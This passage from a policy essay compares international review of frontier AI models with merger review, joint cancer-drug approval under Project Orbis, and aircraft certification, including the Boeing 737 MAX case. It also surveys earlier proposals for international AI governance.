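Once people have copied the weights of an open-weight model, however, neither the developer nor any government can get them back. The parliamentary committee asks for stronger safeguards before such "irreversible release". In October 2026, AISI tested one possible safeguard, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, on open-weight models that work with proteins. This removed the dangerous abilities and largely preserved the useful ones, but the protection did not reliably survive further training.

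Open models also limit how long a review of closed models can protect people. AISI found in July 2026 that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a government keeps a closed model off the market because of its cyber skills, defenders may have about half a year to repair their systems before anyone can download a comparable open model. That time may be worth having, but the effect of a merger prohibition normally lasts as long as the companies stay apart.

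### Cancer medicines and aircraft

Some people think that governments should look to safety regulation rather than merger review, since a dangerous model has more in common with a faulty aircraft than with a monopoly. OpenAI, for example, treats the safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power as an ideal, but warns that their rigour will be hard to match because models become more complex in unpredictable ways at each new level of capability.

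Two systems of international cooperation are worth testing against the same premises. In Project Orbis, medicines regulators in several countries review new cancer treatments together. In aircraft certification, countries largely accept the work of the authority in the manufacturer's home country.

| Premise | Cancer medicines | Aircraft | Frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several authorities review the same thing | Yes, using largely the same trial data | Partly; the home authority does most of the work | Yes, but few authorities have access |
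| The company needs their approval | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| The authorities apply similar tests | Yes | Yes, under closely matched technical standards | Only for some kinds of test |
| The review comes before the harm | Mostly; trials on people need separate permission | Mostly; test flights need separate permission | For misuse by customers, but not for accidents in development |
| The thing reviewed stays the same | Mostly; important changes need approval | Mostly; important changes need approval | No |

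The FDA, the American medicines regulator, started Project Orbis in 2019. A company taking part applies at about the same time to the FDA and to some or all of the partner regulators, which include those of Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the UK. The FDA usually coordinates, and the regulators discuss the evidence and share their assessments, but each decides under its own law. A regulator that joins late can still use the FDA's completed review. In September 2019 the American, Australian and Canadian regulators simultaneously approved a combination of the drugs lenvatinib and pembrolizumab for certain cancers of the womb.

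This looks much like the joint British and American tests of 2024, with compulsory approval added. It also offers a way to address harm during development, since a company needs permission to give an experimental drug to its first patient, years before it asks to sell the drug. OpenAI's proposal for safety documents during training would serve a similar purpose, especially if the company had to show them to someone outside the company.

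But Project Orbis works under unusually favourable conditions. The companies want to sell the drug soon, patients with few other options want to take it, and the regulators rely on trial methods they have harmonised since the 1990s. Also, a mistake by one regulator mainly affects patients in its own country, so regulators can accept each other's different decisions more easily than governments can when a model's harms cross borders.

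Aircraft regulators rely on each other more heavily than merger authorities do. The home authority checks a new design and issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. Under agreements such as the one between the EU and the United States, the foreign authority then validates the certificate. It concentrates on features that are new or especially important for safety and accepts most of the home authority's other findings.

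The Boeing 737 MAX shows both the value and the danger of this arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in 2017, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and other countries accepted the result. A fault in a single sensor could cause the aircraft's new flight-control software to push its nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the second, China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European officials reviewed the repairs themselves and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

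Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1960s, so the FAA did not have to certify the whole design as new. A developer could likewise describe a much more capable model as an update. Aviation still handles change better than merger review does, because its rules separate major changes from minor ones and its authorities can order repairs to every aircraft of a type. Reviewers of models would have to create their own distinction between major and minor updates, perhaps based on whether an update gives the model new tools or raises its scores on dangerous tasks.

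On the five premises alone, the regulation of either medicines or aircraft would be a better guide than merger review to what a mature review of frontier models might look like. Medicines regulation has the better precedent for permission during development, and aircraft regulation for updates and for reliance on a home authority. But both depend on compulsory approval and technical standards that AI does not yet have. Merger officials have more practice working with foreign colleagues who read the same evidence differently and whose decision could ruin the outcome in the officials' own country. They have also had to do this while their governments quarrelled about whose companies the rules favoured. AISI and its American counterpart worked under the same conditions in 2026.

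### Earlier proposals

People have suggested many international models for overseeing AI, but no published proposal seems to build frontier model review mainly on the network of competition authorities. *From principles to practice* probably comes closest. It calls for coordinated supervision of large language models by the authorities responsible for competition, financial stability, data protection, telecommunications and intellectual property. Its examples include forums in Britain and Canada where regulators from the same country meet. Such coordination addresses a different problem, since one chatbot may concern both a bank regulator and a privacy regulator.

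The larger debate has been about whether to have one central body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weighed the advantages and disadvantages using the history of other international regimes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses an organisation that would set common standards, help countries to meet them and monitor compliance. It mentions that some observers want large data centres to be inspected, partly as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

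Kerry and colleagues consider such centralisation premature. They prefer a "network of networks", in which many groups of governments and experts work in parallel, and they welcome some duplication because one group may succeed where another fails. Their main example is the internet, which runs on common technical standards without a central government. The ICN would have been at least as good an example, since its members are public authorities that make binding decisions, though they do so in their own jurisdictions rather than through the network.

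Leicht is more pessimistic than either side. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that national interests, political incentives and bad timing make it nearly impossible to agree on meaningful international rules in advance. He would rather focus on how countries react once transformative AI is in use. The White House's treatment of AISI partly supports his view. But competition authorities built much of their cooperation case by case, without first agreeing on binding rules, so two institutes could still work together on the next model even if grand agreements fail.

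### Issues that need no joint review

International cooperation takes time and expert staff, and many AI issues do not justify it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine policy areas against four questions: whether the effects cross borders, whether companies could escape the rules by moving to a laxer country, whether some governments lack the capacity to do the work themselves, and whether it would help if national systems were compatible.

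They found that cooperation had strong benefits for model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management procedures, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and tracing where content comes from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction.

The four questions help narrow down what a joint review of a frontier model should contain. The answers to all four favour including a test of whether the model can break into a power company's network. The attack could come from any country, a developer could launch first in a country that doesn't test, few governments have the staff to run the test, and a common method would save everyone work. The case for including a test of whether the model treats loan applicants fairly is much weaker. Discrimination law differs between countries, most of the harm falls on local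 applicants, and a bank cannot escape its own regulator by choosing a foreign model. A French regulator might borrow a British test for bias, but it need not wait for the British result before deciding what French banks may use.
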